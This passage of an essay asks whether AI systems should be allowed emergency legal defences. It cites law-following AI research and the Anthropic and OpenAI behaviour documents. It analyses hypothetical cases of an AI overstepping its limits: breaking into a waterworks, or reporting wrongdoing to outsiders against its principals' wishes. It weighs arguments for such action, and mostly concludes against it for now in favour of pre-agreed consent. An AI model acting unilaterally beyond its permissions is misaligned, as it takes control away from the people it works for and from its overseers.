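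To set aside money for this, Hernandez Delgado suggests treating an advanced AI system like the entities in Spanish law, such as investment funds, that lack legal personality but hold their own assets and can be sued. The system would have a separate pool of money for fines and damages. This would help a waterworks recover its losses, but the pool should not replace the developer's own liability, or careless developers could limit their losses by keeping the pool small.

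### Would a system without defences be stricter than the law?

A strong objection to the case against allowing an AI any of these pleas is that the law itself contains emergency defences. In many legal systems, a passer-by who breaks a car window to free a child from the heat has a defence. An AI system that treats every prohibition as absolute would leave the child in the car, and so would be stricter than the law it was supposed to follow.

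This matters for the growing research on making AI systems obey the law. O'Keefe uses "law-following AI" for systems designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Kolt and Caputo's survey of "legal alignment" covers similar ideas, including systems that follow the rules that would apply to them if they were human. Recent laws in California and New York also refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. If AI conduct is judged by the standard for humans, it is natural to include human defences too. Kolt and colleagues write that a legally aligned coding system would not engage in "unlawful" hacking, which leaves room to argue that some emergency intrusions are lawful.

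O'Keefe treats the strictness of law-following AI as an open research question. He asks when a system should be able to take actions that it predicts may be unlawful, and answers "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws, because it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts and because legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. Neither of these reasons is specifically about saving lives, but both would be compatible with a limited emergency exception. The workshop's report agrees that obedience to many laws should probably not be perfect.

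O'Keefe originally proposed that AI systems should have legal duties but no rights. O'Keefe and colleagues also report an objection from the workshop that judging fairly whether a system has broken a duty might require giving it some rights, including rights that give rise to an affirmative defence. A defendant who raises such a defence admits the act but gives a reason not to be held liable, much as a state does when it pleads distress. O'Keefe and colleagues accept the objection and leave the question of which rights are needed to later work. Without those rights, a system could be in breach of a duty where a human would not be liable.

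Still, a defence usually permits an act without requiring it. The passer-by may break the window, but in many places he commits no offence if he walks on. The law will therefore often allow a developer to forbid its system to use a defence that a human would have. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound, to which developers can add stricter limits. The false-alarm figures are a reason to add them, because a system may judge millions of ambiguous messages, while a passer-by sees one child in one car.

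A system that searches for defences may also find too many. O'Keefe wants to distinguish a good-faith effort to follow the law from rationalization. One option he considers is to have the system predict what a court would decide, without counting on bribed judges or hidden evidence. This would work reasonably well for the car window, because courts have dealt with similar cases, but it would give much less guidance on the waterworks, where a court would have few precedents for an intrusion by software with no mandate.

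Hernandez Delgado adds that a system which follows only the letter of the law may defeat the law's purpose. An emergency exception is open to this problem because words such as "imminent" and "reasonable" leave much to judgement. But a system that applies the spirit of the law must make moral judgements about what a rule is for, and law-following AI was partly meant to avoid such judgements.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their systems

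AI companies have already had to choose between these positions in the documents that describe how their systems should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains a limited counterpart to the plea of distress. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses, but Claude should still point users to emergency services or give basic safety information if a life is at risk. This exception only lets Claude provide information, so it would cover telling the programmer who had swallowed pills that he should call an ambulance, but not searching his employer's files.

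The constitution is much more restrictive about acting for the public. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to take high-stakes actions on its own that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe wrongdoing to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle, once other options have failed. But for now it wants Claude to rule this out, because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet and mistakes could be very harmful. This reasoning resembles the false-alarm argument, and it leaves open a wider exception if the error rate falls.

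OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, leads to a similar result. The February 2025 version required them to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions, as O'Keefe noted. The late 2025 version also requires them to try to reduce imminent danger to people that becomes apparent in a conversation, but forbids them to adopt goals of their own, such as self-preservation, or to act as enforcers of law or morality. Under this approach, the system that found the poisoned water should alert the people it works for and should not break into the waterworks.

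Both companies therefore accept a limited duty towards a user in danger but reject anything like a general plea of necessity. This is sensible while false alarms are common and nobody has given these systems a public mandate, but it could leave the city to suffer harm if the waterworks did not answer the telephone.

People can reduce that drawback by agreeing on exceptions before an emergency. Many hospitals let a doctor open a restricted record in an emergency if she gives a reason and someone reviews the access later. When the woman first installs the health assistant, it could ask whether it may call an ambulance if she describes dangerous symptoms and stops responding. Waterworks could give chosen security companies a way to stop the pumps for ten minutes while an engineer checks them. The system would then have consent for a defined act and would not need a plea. It should leave the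 network as soon as the danger is over and give the owner a full record of what it did.
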